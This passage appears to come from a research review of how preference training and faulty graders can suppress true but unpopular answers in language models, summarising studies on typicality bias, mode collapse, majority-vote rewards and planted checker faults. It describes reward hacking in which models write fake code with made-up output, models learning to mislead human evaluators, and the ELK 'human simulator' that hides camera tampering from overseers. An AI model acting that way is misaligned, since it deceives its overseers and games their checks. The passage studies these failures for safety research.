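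Length probably matters too, because an unexpected detail lowers the score much less in a long answer than in a caption. Adding three words that match nothing to a nine-word caption cuts its share of matching words by a quarter, while adding a ten-word sentence that matches nothing to a 200-word answer cuts the share by only about 5%. Differences elsewhere in the long answer can easily outweigh that.

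None of this shows how BLEU scores a true claim that its references contradict. Chang and colleagues measured success mainly by what people or model judges preferred, so a correct answer that both disliked would have counted against the method. The evidence from captions and translations has a similar gap. It documents the loss of specific detail well, but mostly detail that annotators left out rather than detail they would have disputed. Anyone who captioned the street scene would agree that there was a blue sign if they looked again. A test comparable to the bacterium answer would need images that most annotators misread and a model that described them correctly before training.

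## What preference training does to unusual answers

Training on people's choices can also disadvantage unusual answers, because raters may prefer a familiar answer even when they consider both equally correct. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and argues that it is a major cause of mode collapse, in which a trained model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers.

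### How strongly raters favour familiar text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. To test for this in preference data, Zhang and colleagues needed a number for how familiar a piece of text is. They used the probability that a base model gives it. A base model has learned to predict a huge amount of text but has had no training on preferences. They then split the reward into quality and familiarity:

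r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · ln π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, π_ref is the base model's probability for it, and ε is noise that affects every answer to a prompt equally. The weight α measures the bias. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers earns the higher reward.

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with the same prompt and correctness rating, and checked whether raters had found the more typical one more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When a response goes from one standard deviation less typical than the other response to one standard deviation more typical, its predicted chance of being rated more helpful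 rises by 17 to 19 percentage points. A broader analysis of 28,283 pairs, adjusted for correctness, gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

Another of their checks is weaker because it doesn't hold correctness fixed. Across four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would be 50%, but this may be because correct answers are more probable.

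In the matched pairs, "equally correct" only means that the raters gave both responses the same mark for correctness. If a rater had marked "a bacterium" wrong and "stress" right, that pair would not be in the sample. The estimates therefore measure a penalty in addition to any that arises when raters disbelieve an unusual answer. Part of the measured penalty may be legitimate, since a typical response may be clearer or better organised than an odd one, and helpfulness ratings should reflect that.

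### Why a small bias can narrow a model

In training with a KL penalty, the best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). If we put the biased reward into that formula, the familiarity term becomes exp(α ln π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise term cancels, which leaves

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

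When two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both, so training raises their relative odds to the power γ. Without the bias, γ is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose the model starts out naming only *H. pylori* 19 times as often as it names both *H. pylori* and painkillers, and the two answers are equally good. If γ is 2, the final odds are 19², or 361 to 1. Zhang and colleagues describe typicality as a tiebreaker because it decides between equally good answers.

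It is tempting to put the HelpSteer estimate straight into this formula. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, γ would be 6.7, and odds of 19 to 1 would become about 370 million to 1. But this mixes up two measures of probability. The regression used the average log-likelihood per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. If both answers are T tokens long, the average is the total divided by T, and the exponent is

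γ = 1 + α/(βT)

The exponent is 1.57 for answers of ten tokens, which turns odds of 19 to 1 into about 100 to 1. For answers of 100 tokens it is about 1.06, which gives only 22 to 1. But longer answers usually differ by far more than 19 to 1 in total probability, so the gap per token is a more useful starting point. A gap of 0.4 in average log-likelihood multiplies the odds of the more typical answer by exp(0.57 × 0.4 / 0.1), or about 10, whatever their length. If the answers differ in length, no single exponent applies.

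### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no further training. The user asks for several answers, each with its probability, instead of one. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, and that the most typical response to a request for a range of answers is a varied set.

They tested this on 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state", drawing 100 answers per question. With an ordinary prompt, the models gave an average of 10% of the correct answers. With the new prompt they gave 67%, and the share of their answers that were correct fell only from 100% to 96%. Claude 4 Sonnet had said "California" 95 times out of 100 and named only two states. With the new prompt, it said "California" five times and named 20 states. Most of the average gain came from asking for a list,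 since asking for several answers without probabilities reached 64%.

The team also measured the variety of creative writing from Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, at successive stages of training. With ordinary prompts, its variety score fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after preference training, or 24% of the base model's level. The new prompt raised the score to about 15%, or 66.8% of the base model's level, recovering a little over half of the lost variety.

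The trained model therefore retained much of the missing content but stated it less often. This still counts as suppression, although a user can recover some of the content by asking differently. For example, a model that always gives stress as the cause of ulcers might still list "bacterial infection" fourth when asked for five causes. The user would have to know to ask for a list and then take the fourth entry seriously.

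The stated probabilities could mislead that user. For US states, *Verbalized Sampling* compares them with how often each state appeared as an answer in a large collection of web pages, and finds a fairly close match. The method aims for this match because it tries to recover what the model learned from text. But a stated probability of 5% may therefore depend more on how often people write something than on the evidence for it.

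The remedy also did little for questions with a single correct answer. On 300 factual questions from SimpleQA, the models' first answers were right 31.0% of the time with ordinary prompts and 32.9% with the basic version of the new prompt. At least one of five answers was right for 43.0% and 44.8% of questions, respectively. Asking the models to reason step by step helped slightly more. On this test, then, changing the prompt produced few additional correct answers. This result doesn't settle whether preference training had removed correct answers, because the comparison included no base models and SimpleQA's questions tend to be obscure rather than disputed.

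### How much of the loss comes from preferences

Only some stages of a chatbot's training use raters' choices. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, through each stage of two training programmes. The "Think" programme teaches the model to reason at length before answering, while "Instruct" teaches it to answer directly. In both, the model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, and finally practises tasks that a program can check.

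They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Programme | Imitation | Preference pairs | Checkable tasks | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Imitation reduced variety more than any other stage in both programmes. Karouzos and colleagues link the steep fall in Think's variety to its examples, which came from only two other models. Instruct had a wider range of examples, so it had more variety left for the preference stage to remove. Base models trained directly on the checkable tasks kept 93% of their variety on average.

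This counts against the idea that raters' taste explains most of mode collapse. But it isn't a clean test of human typicality bias, since language models judged some of the Olmo preference pairs. The models that wrote the examples had also been trained, and may have passed on any narrowness they acquired. Still, anyone who compares only a base model with a finished chatbot will blame preference training for losses that happened earlier.

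Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting alone cannot undo the collapse, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but the two teams tried different methods. Karouzos and colleagues switched off the Think model's reasoning and found that its answers stayed just as similar to one another while its accuracy fell. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they did not ask the model for a list of answers.

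Preference training can also narrow a model's output for reasons unrelated to what raters prefer. *ECHO* (2026) traces a collapse in vocabulary to a shift in the model's internal state that is common to preferred and rejected answers. The training objective compares the two answers, so a change that affects both barely alters it. If the shift grows large enough, it makes one token more likely than those the model would otherwise have produced. In those experiments, penalising the shift prevented the collapse without any change to the preference data.

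Imitation does not always make a model less varied, either. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people by how often two independent answers to the same question match. If people split 60 to 40 between two answers, two people's answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If a model always gives the majority answer, its answers always match, so the ratio of its match rate to the human rate is 1/0.52, or about 1.9. On opinion surveys, three of the four models tested started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough training on real responses, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were initially more varied than the human programmers.

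A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the model gives the right answers the right weight. If people split 60 to 40 in favour of stress and the model splits 60 to 40 in favour of a bacterium, the ratio is still exactly 1. Like other measures of variety, the ratio can show that a model's answers have become more alike, but not whether any of the lost answers were true.

### Lost views and lost errors

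Karouzos and colleagues partly separated the removal of mistakes from the loss of good variety, using six tasks with checkable answers. They measured variety among all of a model's answers and then among the correct ones only. If training had only filtered out mistakes, the correct answers would be as varied as before. On a test of following precise instructions, 83.4% of the fall in variety remained when they looked only at correct answers, so training had mostly narrowed the range of good responses. On a set of short Python problems the figure was 38%, so most of the lost variety there came from removing wrong answers. The filtering view therefore fits the Python result fairly well but the instruction-following result badly.

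This was not possible for opinions, which have no answer key. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, the Think model lost 78% of its variety in meaning, yet many pairs of its answers still contradicted each other. Either the model still expressed different positions in similar language or it was incoherent, and the measure cannot distinguish between the two. The Instruct model's answers contradicted each other less often, which suggests that it had settled on fewer positions.

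*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) reports a similar result. When models simulated groups of people, those with preference training generally showed less variety in their concepts than versions trained only to follow instructions. No model of either kind was as varied as people. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) also cites several earlier studies in which RLHF concentrated a model's answers to survey questions on a few options.

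A model's answers can become more alike while each one includes more information. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) raises this possibility after observing that preference-trained models write longer answers, and tests whether they lose only low-quality information. For example, a base model might say "stress" in half of its answers and "a bacterium" in the other half, while the trained version mentions both every time. Most measures of variety would then show a collapse, even though the trained version makes the unusual claim, the bacterium, twice as often.

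It therefore makes sense to count claims instead of comparing whole answers. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) does this for 155 topics across 12 countries and reports that the variety of factual claims in models' outputs has generally increased over time. That is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the suppression argument, in which each round of preference training removes more claims. But successive models also differ in size and training data, so preference training could still have removed claims that a larger model would otherwise have made.

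### When the unusual answer is the only true one

Typicality bias has its clearest effect among equally good answers, such as the names of US states. The ulcer question in the early 1980s was different, because the familiar answer was false. We can extend the formula to this case. Let k be how many times as often the starting model says "stress" as "a bacterium", and let Δ be the reward advantage that raters would give the bacterium on its merits. The total gap in its favour is then

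Δ − α ln k

Training makes the true answer more likely, relative to the false one, only if this is positive. Take k as 19 and α as 0.57, and treat each answer as a single token, so that the average and total log-likelihoods are the same. Familiarity is then worth 0.57 × ln 19, or about 1.7, in favour of stress. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the bacterium needs the support of more than 84% of unbiased raters just to hold its ground. If the starting model says "stress" only twice as often, 60% is enough. (Zhang and colleagues estimated α on full-length responses, so this is an illustration, not a prediction for one-word answers.)

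Typicality bias therefore matters most for truths that raters recognise by a modest margin. If nearly all of them know the right answer, quality outweighs familiarity. If most of them believe the wrong one, Δ is negative and the true answer loses even without the bias. Perceived correctness and familiarity may be hard to separate in practice, because familiar statements also tend to seem truer. If so, some of the bias will lower the correctness ratings of unusual answers, and comparing the matched pairs from HelpSteer will not detect it.

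A majority preference may also be less reliable than it looks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often make up an answer on the spot because the task requires one. In their analysis of two datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They think judgements of clear differences in quality are more reliable than judgements about values. A judgement about the cause of ulcers from a rater who has never thought about it may be among the less reliable ones. The optimiser will amplify a narrow majority whether or not its members held an opinion beforehand.

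Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models to estimate after every token what score the finished answer will earn. In a small but direct test of how a reward model treats a true addition, one of these models, built on Qwen3-32B, scored several answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" "Rome" alone scored highest. When the answer continued "also known as The Eternal City", the score dropped, then recovered only partly once it was clear that the addition was correct. Additions that made the answer wrong, such as "The City of Love", also lowered the score.

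The drop in the middle makes sense, because any continuation might contain a mistake. But the finished answer contained no mistakes and still received a lower reward than "Rome" alone. The painkiller answer could lose in the same way. Even a slight difference in reward would affect training. At a β of 0.1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the shorter answer by about 2.7.

This result comes from one question and one reward model, and Rome's nickname is hardly an unusual claim. The model also scored "It is Rome" below "Rome", so it was most likely rewarding brevity on a question that needs only a name. A question about the causes of ulcers calls for a longer answer, and a reward model might well give a good score to one that mentions painkillers.

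### Whether trained judges share the bias

Language models now do much of the grading, so typicality bias could compound. If preference training taught models both to write predictable text and to favour it as judges, each generation would push the next further towards the typical. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, using short stories from two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At every stage of training, they had each model write stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family.

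The writing did become more predictable. The trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr, as measured with a base model from the other family. Almost all of that change came when the models learned to imitate examples, before any preference training, which fits the Olmo 3 results.

Training hardly changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. When asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one was even one percentage point stronger than its base model's. The estimate is imprecise because there were only ten writing prompts, but a rise of more than about five points is unlikely even for the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to story length and presentation order. It also made them unreliable when asked which story was more creative. One Zephyr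 judge chose a scrambled version over the original 87% of the time.

For stories, then, a model can write more conventionally without grading more conventionally. This is good news for developers who use trained models as judges, though both model families are small and far from current. The result doesn't show whether a trained judge becomes less willing to accept a surprising fact. It also doesn't show that the raters are unbiased, since a judge that barely changes in training can keep a bias it already had. The OLMo-2 base model, for example, leaned slightly towards predictable stories before preference training.

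### Agreeing with users and persuading raters

People often discuss suppression together with sycophancy. Both can make a model state a falsehood that people like, but only sycophancy makes the answer depend on what the user believes. Suppose one user says that bacteria cause ulcers and another says that stress does. A sycophantic model agrees with each of them. A model that suppresses the bacterial explanation blames stress in both conversations. Sycophancy could even lead a model to state a truth it otherwise suppresses, if the user already believes it. To measure suppression, researchers therefore need to ask neutral questions, or vary the user's stated opinion and average over the results.

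A model might also learn to defend wrong answers more convincingly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators but not at reading comprehension or programming. Other researchers later inspected the code and found that, in the reading task, the training pipeline had cut the stories so short that the model usually could not have known the answer, and that the reward model never saw the story. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose with the reward. They repeated only one of the settings and none of the tests with people. Wen and colleagues replied that real raters also lack the time to check long documents.

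A persuasive model leads raters to accept more false answers, whereas suppression begins when raters reject a true one. A model could do both, but a study that counts only how often people accept false answers cannot detect suppression.

### When preference training made models more truthful

In the corrected reading experiment, preference training made the model more accurate once the reward model could compare an answer with the story. The reward model, whose scores were used for the training, had learned from people's general preferences between chatbot answers, not from an answer key for the task.

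TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. OpenAI reported in 2022 that its InstructGPT models, which it had trained on people's comparisons, generally answered these questions more truthfully than the GPT-3 models they came from. If raters always rewarded what most people believe, we would expect the opposite. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model lost 79% of its variety on TruthfulQA, but they did not separate true answers from false ones. Some of the lost answers may have been myths, so the loss of variety may be an improvement.

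Gains like these may come partly from knowledge the reward model already contains. Nikulkov trained standard reward models of several sizes on the same preference data and tested how well they picked out factually correct answers. Those built on Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters scored between 28 and 40 out of 100, while those with 14 and 32 billion scored 68 and 73. Since the training data was the same, the larger models probably did better because they already contained more relevant knowledge. That knowledge should protect truths that are well documented but little known among raters, but it offers less protection to a claim like the one about the bacterium in 1983, which both the raters and most of the available text would have contradicted.

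Also, experts had already corrected the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and a careful rater could look up the corrections. In this respect, InstructGPT's raters were like the mid-1990s doctors who had accepted a bacterial cause.

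## Training experiments in which the grader rejects correct answers

Researchers who study chatbots can rarely tell whether an answer that disappeared in training was true. With arithmetic, they know the right answer to every question, so they can add a single fault to an otherwise perfect checker, use it to train a model, and see what happens to the correct answers the checker rejects.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

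Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Before training, the models solved roughly a fifth of them. Each model trained for 500 steps. At each step, it gave four answers to each of 64 new sums, and training compared the four scores for each sum. The team then tested the models on 500 further sums, using a checker without the fault.

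Some of the planted faults imitate those of real matching rules. In one run, the checker rejected correct answers if the response contained the marker that opens a displayed formula, which the models often used. Another run reversed this and rejected correct answers without the marker. For comparison, other runs rejected correct answers at random or accepted certain wrong ones:

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
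|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

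When the checker rejected answers with the marker, the models first stopped using it and then learned to add almost as well as usual. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with the marker, one correct answer without it and one wrong answer. Only the correct answer without the marker earns a reward, so it scores +1.73 relative to the group and the others score −0.58 each. Training therefore makes the two correct answers with the marker less likely, but the model still gets better at addition because the rewarded answer uses the same arithmetic.

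OLMo was an exception in one run, losing about nine points when the checker rejected answers without the marker. It lost even more when the checker rejected half of its correct answers at random, probably because a model can learn to avoid predictable rejections but not random ones.

The most extreme checker rejected every correct response that a language detector classified as English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo filled its responses with repeated English words, which stopped the detector from classifying them as English. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though after a longer delay.

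### Truths with no other wording

In these runs, the model kept giving correct answers because it could find another way to state them. Egashira and colleagues argue that learning would stall if a checker rejected every answer on a subject, although they did not test this. Every answer would earn 0, so the rewards would neither teach the model anything about the subject nor make it lose what it already knew.

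The bacterium answer would have fared worse in the early 1980s, because graders would also have rewarded "stress". If graders reject a correct answer in every form, training can't make the model more likely to give it, and makes the model less likely to give it whenever they reward a competing answer.

The runs that accepted wrong answers show that rewarding mistakes can do a lot of damage. When the checker accepted any response containing "python", the models wrote imitation computer code and made up its output, which was usually wrong, rather than just adding the word to sound working. Rewarding "certainly" did less harm because a correct solution could begin with that word, but once nearly every response earned a reward, the reward did little to improve the model.

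The number of errors a checker made at the start was a poor guide to how much it harmed the models. One checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at first but produced worse models, especially with OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it steadily pushed the models towards overestimates or underestimates. Graders with a shared false belief would also push a model in one direction.

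How consistently the checker made its mistake also mattered. When it rewarded "python" only half the time, training was close to normal. Correct answers always received a reward of 1, while wrong answers containing the word averaged 0.5. By the same reasoning, a panel divided over a false answer should do much less harm than one that unanimously accepts it, provided the panel reliably accepts the true answer.

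A model might keep an unpopular claim by hedging it. Graders in 1984 might have accepted "Doctors usually blame stress, but a new study points to a bacterium", even if they rejected "a bacterium" alone. The model would have to produce such a sentence occasionally before training could reward it. Even then, wording that satisfies the grader may not help the user. Qwen's sums were correct, for example, but an English speaker might not have been able to follow the working.

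The team repeated the main runs with different random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, and saw the same broad pattern. However, all of these models were learning sums, which have undisputed answers.

### Repairing a real checker

Xu and colleagues tested what happens when developers repair the natural faults of a matching rule. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 mathematics questions, chosen because the rule had wrongly rejected answers to them. In one run the rule alone gave the rewards. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter model called TinyV re-examined every answer the rule rejected and could overturn the verdict. The results were as follows:

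| Test set | Rule alone | Rule with TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% |
| MATH-500 | 72.40% | 73.40% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.65% | 32.40% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% |

Nearly all of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check with rules. The repair view predicts this, since a better grader should help most where the old one made mistakes. The small drop on AMC equals about one question.

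The rule's mistakes seem to have done most of their harm early in training, by rejecting correct answers to hard questions. The rule marked all eight of the model's attempts wrong on about 50% of the questions. Two language models that reviewed the same attempts did so on only 35%. So on about 15% of the questions, the model had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing from it, because all eight attempts earned 0.

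Developers could avoid these grading mistakes by training only on questions with easily checked answers, but a model trained on 5,000 such questions scored 53.01% on HardVerify-Math, below even the model trained with the faulty rule.

This experiment is good evidence that rejecting correct answers limits what a model learns, but it doesn't show that the model learns to suppress those answers. The model trained with the rule alone still improved on HardVerify-Math, though by less. The rejected answers were also mostly ordinary ones written in unfamiliar notation, so the result is weak evidence about claims that graders consider false.

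### Answer keys made from the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang's experiment is closer to the bacterium case because its answer key contained wrong answers that a model had produced. The correct answer then earns nothing, while a mistake that the model is likely to make earns full marks, so J is negative.

Gupta and Joshi report that replacing 10% of the key in this way lowered the average score across five mathematics tests by 1.5 points, and replacing the whole key lowered it by 9.8 points.

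After training, the model was also less likely than the untrained model to answer correctly at least once in several attempts. This is closer to suppression than a drop in average accuracy is, because it suggests that the model lost correct answers it could previously reach by trying again.

However, training can have this effect even with a perfect checker. In the arithmetic experiment, before training, the Qwen model solved 93.8% of sums within 16 attempts when sampled with less randomness than usual. After training with no planted errors, it solved 91.0%. Some of the loss in Zhu and Kang's experiment may therefore have come from a general narrowing of the model's answers rather than from the wrong key.

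### Training on the model's own vote

With a majority-vote reward, the answer key comes from the model being trained, so it can change during training. When a question comes up again, a new vote among the updated model's answers sets the key.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with eight samples. Answer B gets three votes, the correct answer D gets two, and three other answers get one each. B wins, so each sample of B scores +1.29 relative to the group, and every other sample scores −0.77. Training therefore discourages the correct answer as strongly as the three single-vote mistakes, and it increases B's lead in the next vote.

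The individual rewards can still be mostly right, as in the run from Gupta and Joshi's survey that began with 92% correct rewards but only 37% correct majorities. We can work out how scattered the answers must have been. If the majority is right, so is every reward. If it is wrong, there are two sources of error: the winning samples, which should have earned 0, and the correct samples, which should have earned 1. Call their shares of the samples m and c. Then, on a question with a wrong majority,

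share of rewards that are right = 1 − m − c

The majority was wrong on 63% of questions, and 8% of all rewards were wrong, so m + c must have averaged about 0.08 / 0.63, or 13%, on those questions. The other 87% of their samples were various wrong answers that correctly received no reward.

The share of wrong rewards can change during training, because each round makes the winning answer more common. If the winning answer is wrong and grows from 10% to 60% of the samples, at least 60% of the rewards on that question will be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe another run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

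### Which problems the models lost

An average test score can hide these losses, so Lin and colleagues tracked individual problems while three models trained on their own votes. They called a problem degraded if at least half of the model's answers were correct at the start and that share then fell by more than 20 percentage points, and newly learned if the share rose from under 15% to at least 50%. Across the three models and two sets of mathematics problems, 21.6% of problems degraded and 0.7% were newly learned.

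The losses on MATH-500 varied greatly between models:

| Model | Problems degraded | Problems newly learned | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% | 89.1% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy mainly to problems that the models already solved some of the time and came to solve more reliably. Qwen3-4B lost almost nothing because it solved most of the problems reliably early in training, so its votes usually reinforced the right answer.

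For Llama, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the winning answer was still changing from one step to the next, but only 3.3% once it had settled. These figures seem to refer to the problems that the model lost or never solved, where the correct answer had often won early votes. Problems that degraded rarely recovered.

However, the ratio of 21.6% to 0.7% exaggerates the imbalance. Under these definitions, a problem that rises from 30% correct to 95% is not "newly learned", while one that falls from 70% to 45% is "degraded". For example, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by 36 points even though only 0.4% of the problems counted as newly learned.

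Llama's figures are also hard to reconcile. Accuracy on its degraded problems fell by an average of 63 percentage points, so their average final accuracy can't be above 37%. Even if every other group of problems had the highest final accuracy that its definition allows, overall accuracy would be about 45%, not 52.1%. The paper does not explain the difference. Training and testing may have sampled answers differently, but the 53.8% is best treated as a sign of serious losses rather than a precise measurement.

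The losses were largest when the problems were moderately hard for the model. Llama solved almost none of the AIME 2025 problems before training, so its score there could hardly fall. It lost most on MATH-500, where the correct answer was sometimes, but not reliably, the model's most common one. A contested truth that the model states some of the time would be in a similar position. These runs also set the weight of the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the training objective penalized the model for moving away from its original answers.

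### Rewarding the runners-up

Lin and colleagues tried to preserve correct minority answers by giving a small reward to frequent answers that lost the vote. An answer received this reward only if it appeared in at least 8 of 32 samples and the winning answer was still changing. The method doesn't require knowing which answer is correct.

This change alone raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 24.1% to 27.6% for Llama, from 42.3% to 44.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.5% for Qwen3-4B. The team then added two more safeguards. One reduced the rewards while the vote was unstable, and the other skipped many updates on problems where a formerly contested answer had become dominant. With all three in place, the share of Llama's MATH-500 problems that got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. These figures include smaller declines that the 53.8% figure excludes. It isn't clear how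 much of that improvement came from the minority rewards.

Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, instead reward every reasonably common answer according to its share of the samples, adjusted for how confident the model was in it. They add a bonus for confident minority answers. In their example, a wrong answer gets seven votes and the correct answer gets four. A majority vote would give the correct answer no reward, but their method gives it 0.24 before the bonus.

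This approach also helped outside mathematics. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 28.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 26.1% under ordinary majority-vote training. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, it scored 38.9% compared with 35.6%.

Both methods help likely runners-up more than truly unusual answers. Du and colleagues discard the least likely answers to keep training stable, and Lin and colleagues give no minority reward to an answer that appears in 3 of 32 samples. The minority rewards also go to wrong answers that pass the threshold. When Lin and colleagues increased the weight of these rewards beyond a certain point, accuracy fell.

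Higher average accuracy doesn't show that a method protects minority answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* proposes weighting votes by the model's confidence and giving different groups of samples their own answer keys. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, this gave Llama a higher average score than their own method, 29.6% against 29.2%. They attribute the difference to problems the model could already solve, not to fewer problems on which it got worse.

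### Why more votes don't help

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* why collecting more votes before choosing the key can't correct a wrong majority. They consider questions with two possible answers and separate two causes of error. The model may favour the wrong answer overall, or it may favour the right one but happen to give the wrong one more often in a particular set of samples.

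Suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability ρ, and we draw m samples. The chance that the vote goes against the answer the model favours is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This shrinks quickly as m grows. As in Condorcet's theorem, a larger vote therefore helps only if ρ is above one half. If ρ is below one half, a larger vote removes even the chance wins that might have preserved the correct answer.

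As we draw more samples, the error rate over a whole set of questions approaches the share on which the model favours the wrong answer. We also can't tell from the model's agreement with itself which questions these are. In one run on AIME 2025 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's samples came to agree almost completely while its accuracy fell to zero. Its accuracy had started at only 0.8%, so the drop was small, but someone watching only the level of agreement would have thought training was going well.

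Correcting a wrong majority therefore requires information from outside the vote. Gupta and Joshi mention one study in which developers obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented training from collapsing when the developers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

The 2026 analysis also suggests that losses are not always as severe as Lin and colleagues found. Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest model tested, kept about 90% of the MATH-500 problems that its majority vote had solved before training, and it solved some new ones. But the model learned from pairs of winning and losing answers, and the training method also stored unanimous answers and trained on them again if a later vote disagreed. Without that safeguard, final accuracy was 56.3% instead of 58.4%. The two studies also counted losses differently, so we can't tell how much of the gap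 between their results comes from the training method.

Most of this evidence comes from small models and mathematics. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. A stronger model's majority answer would often be correct from the start, so its votes would do less damage on the same problems, but the majority might still be wrong on harder ones.

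A panel of people also differs from a vote among one model's samples. Its members can have different evidence, whereas the samples all come from the same parameters. The panel's opinion doesn't automatically shift towards whatever training last rewarded, so it lacks the feedback that lets a narrow lead in the model's own vote grow. But the model's vote can still change in favour of the correct answer early in training, while a panel convinced that stress causes ulcers would reject the bacterial explanation throughout.

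## Whether models learn to say what is true or what graders believe

The arithmetic and mathematics experiments tested models on questions much like the ones they had trained on. Models also answer questions that nobody has graded, including some on which they have more information than any available grader. Their answers to these questions depend on whether training on graded questions taught them to report the information they have or to predict what graders would accept.

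### Two habits that earn the same reward

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses an imaginary vault to illustrate the problem. An AI system controls the vault to protect a diamond inside. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and picks sequences whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond in place. The system must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't have predicted the video. This is an example of latent knowledge, which is what a model represents internally about facts its supervisors cannot check.

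Developers could ask the system whether the diamond is still there by adding a second output that answers questions, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter. They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. That training could produce either of two reporters. The "direct translator" puts the system's information about the vault into human terms, while the "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Wherever people judge correctly, both give the same answers and receive the same reward, so training doesn't favor either one. They differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, and the simulator then answers that the diamond is safe.

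Suppose doctors in 1983 grade two models on 1,000 medical questions, none of them about ulcers, and grade every answer correctly. One model reports what it knows and the other gives the answer it expects the doctors to mark correct, so both get perfect scores. If both have also worked out that a bacterium causes ulcers, the first will tell a patient so, while the second will say the cause is stress because that is what the doctors believe.

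Now suppose that the doctors are wrong on 20 of the questions. The truthful model earns 980 points and the simulator still earns 1,000, so training favours the simulator. (This assumes that the doctors' mistakes follow some pattern that a model can learn.)

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because the system has already worked out what is going on and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. They don't argue that training is likely to produce the simulator instead. But they want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they keep looking if they find a single consistent scenario in which a method fails.

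### An impossibility theorem

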